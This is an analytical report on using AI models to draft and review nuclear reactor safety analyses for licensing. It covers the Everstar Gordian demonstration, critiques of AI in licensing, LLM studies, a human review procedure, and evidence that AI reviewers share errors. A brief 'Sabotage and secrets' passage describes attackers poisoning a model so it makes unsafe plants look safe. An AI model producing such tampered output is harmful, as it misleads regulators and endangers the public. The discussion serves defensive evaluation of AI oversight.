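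TerraPower is building the Natrium reactor in Wyoming. Its founder, Bill Gates, said in October that the company was using AI "to check our plans, check our designs", and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits. An extra check by AI may well find errors that people missed, but it should not replace the second engineer that Criterion III requires.

### The Everstar demonstration

The best-documented case of **converting an analysis** involves Gordian, a tool from the start-up Everstar. On 26 March 2026, DOE announced that Gordian had taken one day, instead of four to six weeks, to produce the 208-page document described earlier. DOE worked on the test with Everstar, Microsoft, and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* also names the NRC as a partner, though DOE's announcement does not.

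According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), which gives the fullest account, the result was one chapter of an application, chapter 5. It concerned a generic high-temperature gas reactor and drew mainly on a preliminary safety analysis that experts had already written for DOE. Gordian also used two other expert safety analyses, one for the Idaho site and one for microreactor experiments there, along with NRC records and federal regulations.

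Gordian searches these documents for relevant passages, then has a language model write from them, with citations. This technique, *retrieval-augmented generation*, makes the model less likely to invent facts. Experts also wrote instructions for each step. These specified what each section required and told the model to use only material it could cite and to check its own work. People had therefore already analysed the hazards and planned much of the conversion. The test showed that AI could help with the last step of a safety analysis, but it provided little evidence about the earlier steps.

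An expert then checked the document for accuracy, missing information, consistency and writing. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is normally the first issue, before later corrections. That is a respectable result for a day's work, but it doesn't mean the chapter was ready for submission.

Gordian also flagged missing, derived and inconsistent information in its sources. This could be one of its most useful functions, because human reviewers might miss such gaps even after several rounds. The spokesperson said the incomplete output was "not a failure of the tool", because the preliminary source documents were themselves incomplete. That is fair, but it means the test didn't show how Gordian would handle a finished safety analysis.

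Gordian's most serious weakness was that it sometimes failed to distinguish a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose the cooling water in the imaginary reactor normally stays between 280 and 300 °C and must never exceed 340 °C. If a draft gives 340 °C as the top of the normal range, a crew that follows it could use up the entire safety margin without breaking a rule. A citation might not expose the mistake, because the cited document does contain the 340 °C figure.

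Conversion is also risky when two sets of rules use the same term differently. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that the NRC's proposed definition of a design-basis event depends on how often the first failure happens. Many developers of advanced reactors use an existing method based on how often the whole sequence of failures happens, with different thresholds. For example, the main pump stops once in 10 years, but the loss of all three pumps, which have separate power supplies, happens only about once in 100,000 years. A tool that copied the label from one system to the other could put the accident in the wrong category.

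The AI probably does save time, but less than the headline suggests. The four to six weeks is DOE's figure for a typical team, and DOE does not report having a team do the same job for comparison. The single day covers generating the document, not writing the instructions or reviewing the result. At 20 minutes a page, an expert would need about 69 hours, or nearly nine working days, to review 208 pages. In its announcement, DOE doesn't say how long the actual review took or how many errors the expert found.

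DOE plans further work:

- a "reviewing agent" to compare AI-generated documents with NRC guidance and validate that they are ready to submit
- a scoring system that gives Gordian's output a confidence grade
- a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies
- a pilot on approved safety analyses from willing organisations, in a secure computer system (the first test used only open documents)
- in the longer term, more chapters of the application, quality assurance documents, and licences for fuel factories.

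As fissionstack points out in *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, the reviewing agent would be another AI system. It could be good at noticing when a required section is missing. But a document can follow NRC guidance exactly and still contain the wrong temperature, so the people who answer for the application should still judge whether it is "ready to submit".

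### AI at the regulator

The NRC uses AI too, though cautiously. Its latest AI inventory has four entries, while some other federal agencies list hundreds. Officials told FedScoop (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026) that these entries group many uses, most of them still pilots. The best known use is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot launched in August 2025, which uses an OpenAI model to answer staff questions from NRC documents. Staff also have Microsoft Copilot.

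The NRC plans to publish a new AI strategy within months and is exploring AI for licensing, rulemaking and inspections. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, wants employees to know how to challenge an AI result and "when human judgment must prevail", according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The agency has not yet defined those situations for its reviewers.

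Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, says AI is already shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to AI, because the NRC is also under orders to go faster. *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (Axios, 2025) reports that a presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on certain applications. It also describes a plan by Atomic Canyon and Oak Ridge National Laboratory to combine detailed safety simulations with AI that automates parts of the licensing review.

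Faster reviews still depend on people who can recognise a bad analysis, and the NRC is losing some of them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. A new reviewer using SimplifAI can quickly find the rule on backup pumps, but may not think to check whether both pumps draw power from the same switchboard.

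## The case that AI-written safety analysis erodes human control, and the replies

If AI drafts a safety analysis and also helps the regulator to read it, people may end up approving a document that none of them fully understands. Guerra and Khlaaf think this makes generative AI unfit for nuclear licensing. Their November 2025 report also covers radiation limits and small reactors, but its argument about licensing has seven steps:

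1. Licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them.
2. People gain that understanding by doing the analysis.
3. Generated text replaces some of the doing.
4. The text contains errors that look plausible.
5. Reviewers will miss some of those errors.
6. A review careful enough to catch them may take longer than writing the document by hand.
7. Reliance on AI weakens accountability and safety culture.

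AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear-energy permitting.

The argument combines two objections that need different answers. One is that people at the licensee may not understand an AI-written analysis, and the other is that the analysis may contain mistakes. A software company could prove that its tool never makes mistakes without showing that anyone at the licensee understood the result, and engineers who understand an analysis very well can still overlook a wrong number in it.

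### Whether people must do the analysis to understand it

Few people would dispute that licensees should understand their plants' risks, and the British principle FP.4 requires it. The American standard that Guerra and Khlaaf quote, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", is about the result. An American applicant could therefore argue that a correct analysis is enough, even if the licensee doesn't understand it. But the licensee has to use that analysis to run the plant for decades, and revise it whenever the plant changes.

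It is less clear how people come to understand a plant. In the slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, a safety-case specialist who has published with both Guerra and Khlaaf, suggests that people may produce good safety cases because the struggle teaches them about the system. If so, automating the work would do harm. But they may instead produce good cases despite the struggle, much of which goes into coping with complicated documents, and then automation would save effort. Bloomfield presents this as a hypothesis and has not measured how much of the struggle is useful.

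An engineer could face both kinds of struggle in the same week. Suppose she searches the wiring drawings of the imaginary reactor and finds that both backup pumps draw power from one switchboard. She will know why it matters if someone later proposes to take that switchboard out of service for maintenance. She also spends two days moving paragraphs into the layout the NRC requires, and learns very little about the reactor from it. A tool that did both jobs would save her the most time, but she wouldn't know that the pumps share a switchboard.

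One reply is that licensees already depend on analysis they didn't do. They hire contractors to study earthquakes, and their engineers use computer codes to solve equations that nobody could solve by hand. At a 40-year-old plant, nearly everyone has inherited the safety analysis from people who have retired. Regulators accept this provided the licensee can understand the work, so it must be possible to understand an analysis without having done it.

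This reply is a strong answer to the claim that understanding an analysis requires doing it, but it doesn't show that using an LLM is like using a contractor or a computer code. A contractor's engineer can explain why she assumed that two pumps were independent. A computer code normally gives the same answer to the same input, and its developers have compared its results with experiments.

LLMs are less dependable in this respect. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) asked Idaho National Laboratory's AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in reactors. They asked in three different ways and got 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but none of the answers mentioned that the alloy's stiffness falls as it heats up, to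 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000 °F (about 1,090 °C).

When the researchers asked which factor mattered most, the assistant correctly named temperature. The information was available, but only to someone who knew enough to ask for it. The assistant also left out information when they asked how stress affects the time operators take to act. All three answers said that stress slows people down, and none mentioned that some kinds of acute stress make people act faster and commit more errors.

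An LLM's draft could still meet the standard we expect of a contractor if an engineer worked through the reasoning, adopted it as her own and could defend it without the tool. This review would take much of the time the tool was meant to save.

### How much of the work the tool takes over

The complaint about understanding applies to some uses of AI in licensing far more than others, though Guerra and Khlaaf mostly treat them as one activity. If experts have finished an analysis and the tool only reformats it, as in the Everstar demonstration, the experts still understand their own reasoning. Bloomfield likewise proposes separating document production from the understanding that is essential. For format conversion, this is a good answer to the first three steps of the argument.

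But some proposals go further than conversion. Guerra and Khlaaf quote two sample prompts from a September 2024 Microsoft presentation, one of which asks an OpenAI model to describe an image in a nuclear plant's renewal application. The image shows a water intake well, and they object that nobody qualified to work on the application would need to ask. Their criticism of the presentation is fair, but sample prompts are weak evidence of how engineers use the tool.

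The other prompt is more worrying. It gives the model a table of the permits and authorisations that one project needs and asks for a similar table for a project in Pennsylvania. Someone has to work out which permits the new project needs, even though the request looks like reformatting. If the model fills in the table and an engineer only checks that it looks complete, the model has made that decision.

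The same can happen during a conversion. Suppose the original analysis says that the backup pumps are independent but gives no reason, and the new layout has a section for the reason. A good tool would leave the section empty and flag the gap. A tool that wrote a plausible reason would be doing analysis, and readers couldn't tell which statements the engineers had established.

### What NASA's researchers looked for

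Graydon and Lehman, two NASA specialists in safety-critical aircraft systems, examined whether any science supported the enthusiasm for AI-written safety cases. Their *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (March 2025) reported on 14 works. (An *assurance argument* is the reasoning in a safety case, or in a similar case about security or reliability.) Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK nuclear regulator, says that the NASA survey covered at least 42 works, but Graydon and Lehman's own slides give 14.

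Seven of the works proposed that LLMs write arguments or parts of them. Six proposed using LLMs to find *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence too weak. Four proposed translating arguments into formal logic so software could check them. The most common motive was reducing human error, followed by reducing cost.

Only eight of the 14 works described a study of whether the idea worked. Graydon and Lehman found weaknesses in all three kinds of study:

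- *Quizzes.* Researchers asked LLMs about the notation for drawing safety arguments, for example how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in online manuals, so an LLM could pass without being able to analyse a hazard.
- *Replication.* Researchers checked whether an LLM could reproduce an argument or a list of defeaters that people had written. But the examples were older than the LLMs and might have been in their training data. They were also small cases from academic papers, which leave out much of what a real certification needs.
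- *Comparisons.* Researchers tested which LLM or prompt did best, which doesn't show that the best one is good enough.

They found no evidence of an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field. Citing the full NASA report, Guerra and Khlaaf add that none of the studies measured the relative costs of different methods or how automation affects the people who supervise it. A licensee would most need to know these two things.

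The warning that automation "might set the human up to fail" is about engineers who used to analyse the hazards and write the safety argument themselves, and who would now supervise a machine that did part of that work. Graydon and Lehman say that supervising is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people do it. In their view, the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, which can't be automated away, but automation can make it harder to do well and more tempting to skip.

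An engineer who has to write that two pumps are independent must first find out whether they are, but has less reason to check when the sentence is already in a tidy draft with a citation after it. Graydon and Lehman list 14 questions of this kind that researchers would need to answer, including whether people would still notice evidence against a claim and whether they would still look for more evidence when needed.

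They also ask what the AI should be compared with. If an LLM has learned common patterns of flawed argument, people could put those patterns into a checklist for engineers. A fair trial would therefore compare engineers using AI with engineers using a good checklist. Comparing them with unaided engineers would overstate the AI's benefit.

The survey is good evidence that supporters had not proved their case by early 2025. It does not show that LLMs can't do the work, so Guerra and Khlaaf claim more than it supports when they call the promised benefits impossible to achieve. Graydon and Lehman's scepticism rests partly on a general view that LLMs copy patterns in text without regard for truth. That view is a reason to check the output, but it is not a basis for predicting how many errors a check will find.

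### Tests on safety arguments

One of the oldest experiments, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024), is also among the more encouraging. Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two safety cases, one at a time, and asked it to find defeaters. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams, and the other covered a small drone's battery. Human analysts had already found 103 defeaters for the first case and 20 for the second.

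GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched over a third. It missed 17, fewer than 15%, although the researchers had given it only the claims about each system. When they kept asking for more, it produced five reasonable defeaters for the battery case that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging repeated interference, such as the attacks by birds that drones sometimes face.

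The 17 misses show that the model did badly when a defeater challenged an assumption behind the claim. One collider claim relied on detecting the loss of a particular radio-frequency signal. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since the system might mistake a similar one for it, but GPT-3.5 didn't question the choice of signal. The same kind of question applied to the valve's indicator light at Three Mile Island.

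The NASA objections apply here too. The collider case was already public. The researchers also scored GPT-3.5 mainly against flaws that people had found, and people may have missed some. Some of its other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints, and someone has to read and reject those.

Bloomfield tested whether Google's Gemini Pro could restate 285 claims from real safety cases in a simple logical form, with a subject, a verb and an object.

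| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

In one of the 36, the phrase "internal and external non-nominal conditions" lost the words "internal and external". For a reactor, an internal condition might be a failed pump and an external one a flood, so a reader of the shortened claim could not be sure it covered both. The simple logical form is partly responsible, because it leaves little room for qualifications. The 13% shows how easily a qualifier can disappear, but the effect of the logical form means it is not a general error rate for AI conversion.

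Bloomfield checked the results by having the model translate each logical statement back into English. This exposed many of the losses, but he notes that it can miss errors made in the first translation. Suppose the model turns the title of a threat assessment into the claim that the assessment "is adequate", when the source supports only that somebody performed it. Translated back, the claim still reads "is adequate", so the check finds no mismatch. A licensee that asks an AI tool to check its own conversion could have the same problem, so a person should compare the result with the original.

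He also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters from a report on HARDENS, a project that built a demonstration reactor protection system for the NRC. The two models listed similar core risks and differed in useful ways. Neither found the flaw he judged most important, although both found the general class it belonged to. He thought the dialogue helped his understanding, but he also found it persuasive and "somewhat addictive", and warned that it could replace actual thinking.

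In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs as reviewers of whole safety cases from healthcare, cars and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used them to prompt GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to be much use. Yu and colleagues concluded that LLMs can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them. In addition to the quality scores, a licensee would need to know what share of the serious flaws a model found, because a coherent review can miss the most serious one.

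### AI as a critic

These experiments support the reply that AI may find gaps people miss, which Guerra and Khlaaf don't fully answer. Human review also has serious faults. According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to dig the argument out before they can judge it, and some comment mainly on how it is presented. A presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025) similarly noted that safety cases can be large, informal and error-prone, and described LLMs as an inexpensive way to analyse them.

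Guerra and Khlaaf cite a NASA argument against this use: a system that generates similar-sounding text can't be expected to reflect *new* knowledge about how safety arguments fail. That may be true, but much useful criticism isn't new. Bird attacks on drones were already well known when they appeared in GPT-3.5's output, though not to the people who had listed the battery's problems. A shared switchboard is also an old kind of mistake, and a reminder to look for one could be very valuable.

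The consequences of a mistake also differ. If an AI reviewing a draft wrongly reports that two pumps share a switchboard, an engineer spends perhaps half an hour checking the drawings and finds that they don't. But if an AI writing the draft wrongly states that the pumps are independent, the plant may operate on that belief for years. This makes it much easier to defend using AI to criticize a human's draft than using it to write a draft for humans to criticize.

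People may stop looking for flaws when the tool finds none, as the students in Skitka's experiment did when their computer aid gave no alert. A licensee could reduce this risk by having engineers finish their own list of flaws before they see the tool's.

The models in these experiments are now old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest came out in the first half of 2025. Models from 2026 would probably score higher on the same tests, but that would not answer the NASA objections. A better experiment would plant known flaws in an unpublished, full-sized safety case and compare engineers who have the AI with engineers who don't.

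### Comparing answers with pumps

Guerra and Khlaaf support their claim about errors with accuracy scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored less than 50% on a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in November 2024. Guerra and Khlaaf describe this as far below the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems.

The score is out of date, because both companies have released several generations of models since. It was also a poor guide to licensing work at the time, because OpenAI's researchers had picked questions that an earlier model had got wrong, and the models had to answer from memory. Lybeck and colleagues cite a different test, on which the same GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of only 1.5%. That test measures how often a model adds false information when summarising a document it is given, which is closer to converting a finished analysis.

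Even so, Lybeck and colleagues found it easy to make their GPT-4o assistant hallucinate, for instance by asking for the top five publications on microreactors. A single accuracy figure for "AI" therefore means little without a description of the task. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite 2025 reports that newer models were hallucinating more. Those reports covered particular models of that year, so they can't establish a trend that still holds.

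A more basic problem is that the accuracy of answers is different from the reliability of equipment. A plant can compensate for a pump that is only 99% reliable by adding a second, independent pump and by testing and repairing both. But a wrong temperature limit in a safety analysis stays wrong until somebody notices, and a second copy of it gives no protection.

Length matters as well. If a chapter contains 1,000 factual statements and each has a 99% chance of being right, it will contain about ten errors on average. To have a 90% chance of no errors at all, assuming they are independent, each statement would need an accuracy of

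0.9^(1/1000) ≈ 99.99%

Guerra and Khlaaf are right that small error rates add up over a long document. But the comparison with plant equipment doesn't prove their point, because what matters is how many *dangerous* errors are left after review. A 99% accurate tool whose ten errors were all wrong dates in the references could be safer than a more accurate tool whose only error was in the temperature limit.

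### Whether careful review saves any time

The automation-bias experiments give good reason to believe that reviewers will miss some errors. Adelard notes that many proposed nuclear uses of AI are in design and maintenance, where the output may be easier to verify than during operation. The amount of checking then depends on how much the licensee is willing to pay for.

Guerra and Khlaaf think a thorough review would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. Their evidence is a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. The study tested tools from early 2025, and AI coding tools have improved a great deal since. But AI-drafted licensing documents could be slower to check than AI code, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, and a safety argument can't be tested that way.

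The size of the Everstar chapter gives a rough idea of when review stops paying. Suppose two engineers would need five 40-hour weeks to write 208 pages by hand, or 400 hours in all. An AI draft saves labour only if reviewing and correcting it takes less than

400 / 208 ≈ 1.9 hours per page

Counting the time needed to write instructions for the tool would lower the figure. If the draft only converts a finished analysis, an engineer can compare each page with its source in perhaps 20 minutes, which saves a lot of time. If the draft contains new reasoning, she has to look up the pump's test records, check the wiring and consider what the draft leaves out. That could easily take three hours a page, or 624 hours for the chapter, far longer than writing it would have taken.

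Guerra and Khlaaf are therefore probably wrong about the cost of reviewing conversions, but may well be right about the cost of reviewing new analysis. A manager who has promised a large saving on new analysis can deliver it only by cutting the review short.

### Accountability, skill and safety culture

Guerra and Khlaaf also fear that people who rely on AI will stop treating the analysis as their own. A safety culture depends on people taking ownership of their work and learning from incidents, and Guerra and Khlaaf argue that handing those responsibilities to software is the opposite of safety culture. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, add that AI could deskill operators, regulators and even researchers.

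Such losses may not show for a long time. Verma and Williams point out that designers set the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi before construction began, and that both contributed to the severity of the 2011 accident. An engineer who accepts a weak paragraph about flooding today may have retired before it has any consequences.

This is the least tested step in the argument. Guerra and Khlaaf link weak safety culture to past accidents but give no measurements of nuclear engineers before and after adopting AI. The fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors makes the worry more credible, but it doesn't show that the same would happen to people who write safety cases.

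Government and industry usually reply, as Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory does, that an expert still checks the work and remains responsible for it. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, answered the NASA survey with a blog post arguing that LLMs are useful for drafting compliance documents if users restrict them to verifiable sources. The company has a commercial interest in that answer, but the restriction is sensible.

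The reply is legally correct, but the expert may be responsible in name only. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, a 2026 article about US agencies that use LLMs to write regulations, takes a more helpful position. It accepts that LLMs can do useful analysis but argues that agencies must design their procedures so that staff actually oversee the work. For a licensee, this would mean giving the reviewer enough hours for the kind of draft she has, and letting her reject it without having to defend the lost time.

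### Sabotage and secrets

Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that an attacker could tamper with a model or its training data so that it produces documents that make an unsafe plant look safe. These errors would be harder to catch than honest mistakes because the attacker could choose ones that look right.

Critics also worry that sensitive information could leak. AI companies say they need project-specific data to make the tools useful, and knowledge about reactors and nuclear fuel overlaps with knowledge about weapons. Running the model on a secure computer system, as DOE plans for its next pilot, would address much of this concern, but it wouldn't help if someone had tampered with the model before it was installed.

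### The cost of delay

Supporters of using AI in licensing can fairly say that slow licensing also does harm. Microsoft's Nelli Babayan called licensing "the single biggest bottleneck" for new nuclear projects in the 2024 presentation. A 1-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. If it replaces gas plants that emit roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it avoids about 3.2 million tonnes a year, so opening it six months earlier would avoid about 1.6 million tonnes. The benefit would be greater if it replaced coal, whose smoke also kills people.

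It is unclear whether AI can deliver those six months. Guerra and Khlaaf estimate that nuclear development takes 10 to 20 years, and faster writing brings the opening forward only if the project is waiting for the documents. If the engineers are waiting for pump tests, drafting a chapter in one day instead of five weeks saves wages but doesn't make the plant open sooner. In 2022, the NRC denied an application from the reactor company Oklo because it lacked necessary information, even after several requests. Faster drafting would not have supplied that information, although a tool that spots gaps might have shown the company earlier what was missing.

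The climate benefit also depends on where the electricity goes. Guerra and Khlaaf object that much of the new nuclear power is meant for AI data centres, so a new reactor may meet new demand without replacing any gas. People near the plant would then bear the risk without getting the usual benefits. Supporters could answer that the data centres will otherwise run on gas power. That is a reasonable argument for building reactors quickly, but it supports AI-written analysis only if writing the analysis is delaying them.

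### What better models would change

If a future model made no mistakes in safety analysis, reviewers would have no errors to miss, and a slow check would waste money. The claims about errors, missed errors and costly review would all fail.

The claim about understanding would hold even if the analysis were perfect, because the analysis only covers the plant as it was described to the model. A contractor might later move a cable, or an inspector might find that the flood wall is lower than the drawings show. Someone at the plant has to realise that the analysis no longer applies. Staff could ask the model again, but only if they knew there was something to ask. People can reasonably disagree about how much understanding this takes. It is probably less than the original analysts needed, but much more than someone needs to sign the analysis.

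Models will improve without becoming perfect, and reviewers may then miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Different organisations may also make the same mistakes. The NRC's SimplifAI and the project to draft permits for nuclear-powered ships both use OpenAI models. If an applicant and its regulator use closely related models, both may overlook the same flaw. Bloomfield warns that even two different models may not give independent opinions, because their training data have common problems. Better models would make such flaws rarer, but one could still get past every organisation that used them.

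The AI Now Institute justifies the proposed ban mainly by the inaccuracy of LLMs, which is the part of the argument that new models weaken most. The ban would also cover format conversion and searches for missing evidence, where the case against AI is weakest. It would be hard to enforce, because people in the nuclear sector already use generative AI in their daily work and this use is poorly documented, according to Verma and Williams. They want people to declare such use, and a ban would discourage people from declaring it.

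A narrower rule would follow more naturally from the claim about understanding. Licensees could use AI to search, convert and criticise, but no reasoning could enter the safety case unless a named engineer could explain and defend it without the tool. Regulators wouldn't have to rewrite this rule each time a better model appeared, and they could check compliance by asking the engineer to explain the reasoning.

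## Reviewing an AI-drafted safety analysis: a procedure with numbers

An engineer can defend AI-drafted reasoning only if she has had a proper chance to review it. Stein, who works on nuclear energy at the Breakthrough Institute, proposes five controls: independent verification, a clear display of uncertainty, links from every finding to its evidence, regular practice without AI, and responsibility assigned to named people and backed by monitoring of the reviewers. He would judge a tool by whether anyone will catch its errors.

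Stein proposed this scheme, drawing on medicine, aviation and existing nuclear guidance, but reports no trial of it. He was writing about AI that helps people review safety evidence, mainly at a regulator, and set aside AI that builds the risk models. The six steps below extend his controls to a licensee checking an AI draft. They use the example of the imaginary reactor with two backup pumps and a 208-page draft about it.

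### Before anyone reads the draft

**Step 1 is for the licensee to sort the draft by the harm an undetected error could do.** Stein would reserve full independent verification for findings that directly affect the safety case, because it costs too much to use everywhere. The high-harm class would include the fuel's temperature limit, the claim that the pumps are independent and the list of accidents. Page references would go in the low-harm class. An engineer should do the sorting, because an AI tool that overlooks a hazard can't class it as important. The sorting might take a day. It has failed if the high-harm class shrinks as the deadline approaches, or if someone later finds a dangerous error in the low-harm class.

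**Step 2: where the consequences are high, a qualified reviewer writes down her own assessment before she sees the draft.** She works from the plant's drawings and test records. She need not repeat a month of simulations, but she should list the failures that matter and estimate the safety margin. If she has already written that both pumps draw power from one switchboard, she is unlikely to accept a confident claim in the draft that the pumps are independent.

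This step takes the most work because she redoes much of the analysis. It can still fail. Stein cites medical studies in which clinicians who had first judged a case themselves changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice. A written first judgement can't prevent such a switch, but it leaves a record that somebody can question. The licensee should worry if the first assessments borrow the draft's wording or agree with it every time.

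### How much the order matters

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, tried to calculate the effect of letting the AI go first. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of a system's safety problems and an AI alone finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the AI's draft, Siddique assumes that four things reduce what she adds. The draft's framing leaves only 80% of the possible problems in her view, and she spends only 30% of her effort looking for new ones. She keeps 70% of the findings that the AI lacks, and her managers leave her 60% of the usual time. Of the problems the AI missed, she finds

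0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 8.6%

Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or about 68%, which is less than the engineer finds alone. If she does her own analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps, they find about 90%.

Siddique's numbers are illustrative, not measured. The comparison is uneven because only the AI-first calculation includes the cut in time. The engineer-first result falls to about 67% with the same cut, and the AI-first result is still only 70% without it. On these assumptions, a manager who adopts step 2 and then cuts the engineer's hours by 40% loses the whole benefit.

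A better AI would change the answer. Siddique says AI-first work matches the unaided engineer when the AI finds 74% of the problems, but the formula gives about 84% with these inputs. If the AI alone found 95%, starting from its draft would beat putting the engineer first, because in the model she rejects some of the AI's good suggestions. A licensee can't know which case it is in without testing its tool on plants like its own. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement. Until somebody runs them, the case for having the engineer judge first rests mainly on experiments in other fields.

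### Reading the draft

**Step 3: Checking sources and hazard coverage.** For each claim, the reviewer opens the cited document and checks that it supports what the draft says. She then goes through the plant's own hazard list and finds where the draft deals with each item, because a hazard missing from the draft has no citation to check.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI hazard-analysis tool that analysed itself. The dangers the tool listed included broken links between hazards and the losses they could cause, which would hide gaps from reviewers, and details carried over from an earlier analysis of a different system. Good links also help people find errors with a common cause, such as mistakes in five sections that all come from one misread test report. Stein points out that reviewers miss these common causes if they look at conclusions one at a time.

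The licensee should also keep a record of the tool. The commentator fissionstack expects an NRC reviewer to ask one day which version of a model wrote a section and whether anyone has changed its configuration since. In nuclear material accounting, work stops when there is a break in the records until people restore control, and a licensee could treat missing AI records the same way.

At three minutes a claim, checking 1,000 claims takes 50 hours. To save time, the reviewer could check only a sample of the links in the low class. Tracing has failed if a spot check finds citations that lead to the right document but don't support the claim.

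Some claims can't be traced like this. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* notes that it is much easier for a lawyer to check whether a rule fits one court case than whether it fits all of them. Similarly, an engineer can look up a pump's failure rate in a test report, but no single document proves that nothing else could disable both pumps. Claims that nothing is missing therefore belong in the high class, even when they are one sentence long.

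**Step 4: Each result appears beside its assumptions and uncertainty.** Stein wants these, and how close the result is to a threshold, to be main outputs instead of footnotes. Suppose the draft puts the fuel's peak temperature at 1,150 °C, within the limit of 1,200 °C. If the same line shows that the figure assumes fresh fuel and could be 70 °C too low, the reviewer can see that the actual peak might exceed the limit.

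This step requires extra simulation runs and makes the document longer. The range should come from the engineering calculation, not from a language model's stated confidence. DOE's planned confidence grade for Gordian may help people decide how much to trust the tool, but a grade for a whole document won't show which temperature is doubtful. If every page carries the same general caution, readers will soon skip it.

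**Step 5: record disagreement.** The reviewer notes where her judgement differed from the draft, what other explanations she considered and how the difference was settled. Twenty disagreements at two hours each would take 40 hours, a full working week. Stein warns that formal rules won't be enough if managers penalise people who challenge the AI, so the licensee has to allow that time in the review schedule.

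A log with no disagreements in 208 pages is a bad sign, and so is one in which reviewers always settle disagreements in the draft's favor. Siddique suggests a possible reason: an engineer who finds a hazard that the AI didn't list may doubt herself, because the AI has processed far more safety analyses than she has.

**Step 6: state who signs and on what basis.** A signature alone could mean "I assessed this before reading the draft", "I checked this against its sources" or "I read this". Siddique observes that an outside assessor may receive two hazard tables that look identical, although engineers reasoned carefully about one and only edited the other. The assessor should therefore ask how the licensee produced each part. The separate legal duty to verify a design still applies, so the engineer who adopts the draft as her own can't also verify it.

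The drawback is that some engineers will refuse to sign for pages they have only read, and the licensee must then give them more time or leave the material out. Dividing the review time by the number of pages can show that the procedure has failed. Someone who signs for all 208 pages after two eight-hour days has spent an average of less than five minutes on each.

### Why a second AI is not a second reviewer

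Steps 2 and 3 take so many hours that a licensee will be tempted to have another AI do them. DOE's planned "reviewing agent" would do some of this kind of checking. But a second check is valuable because it catches what the first one missed, and AI models tend to miss the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others' answers, it overrated the weaker models because it marked as correct any mistake it would have made itself.

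Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To see what this means, take two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time:

- If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of cases.
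- If shared errors are 7.7 times as common, both are wrong in about 4.9% of cases.

In the second case, when the first judge is wrong, the second is wrong too about six times in ten (4.9 / 8). An independent judge would be wrong less than one time in ten. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their three judges carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

where 0.56 is the average correlation between the judges' errors.

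In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Using a different kind of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of LLMs were also correlated with those of models built specifically to make decisions.

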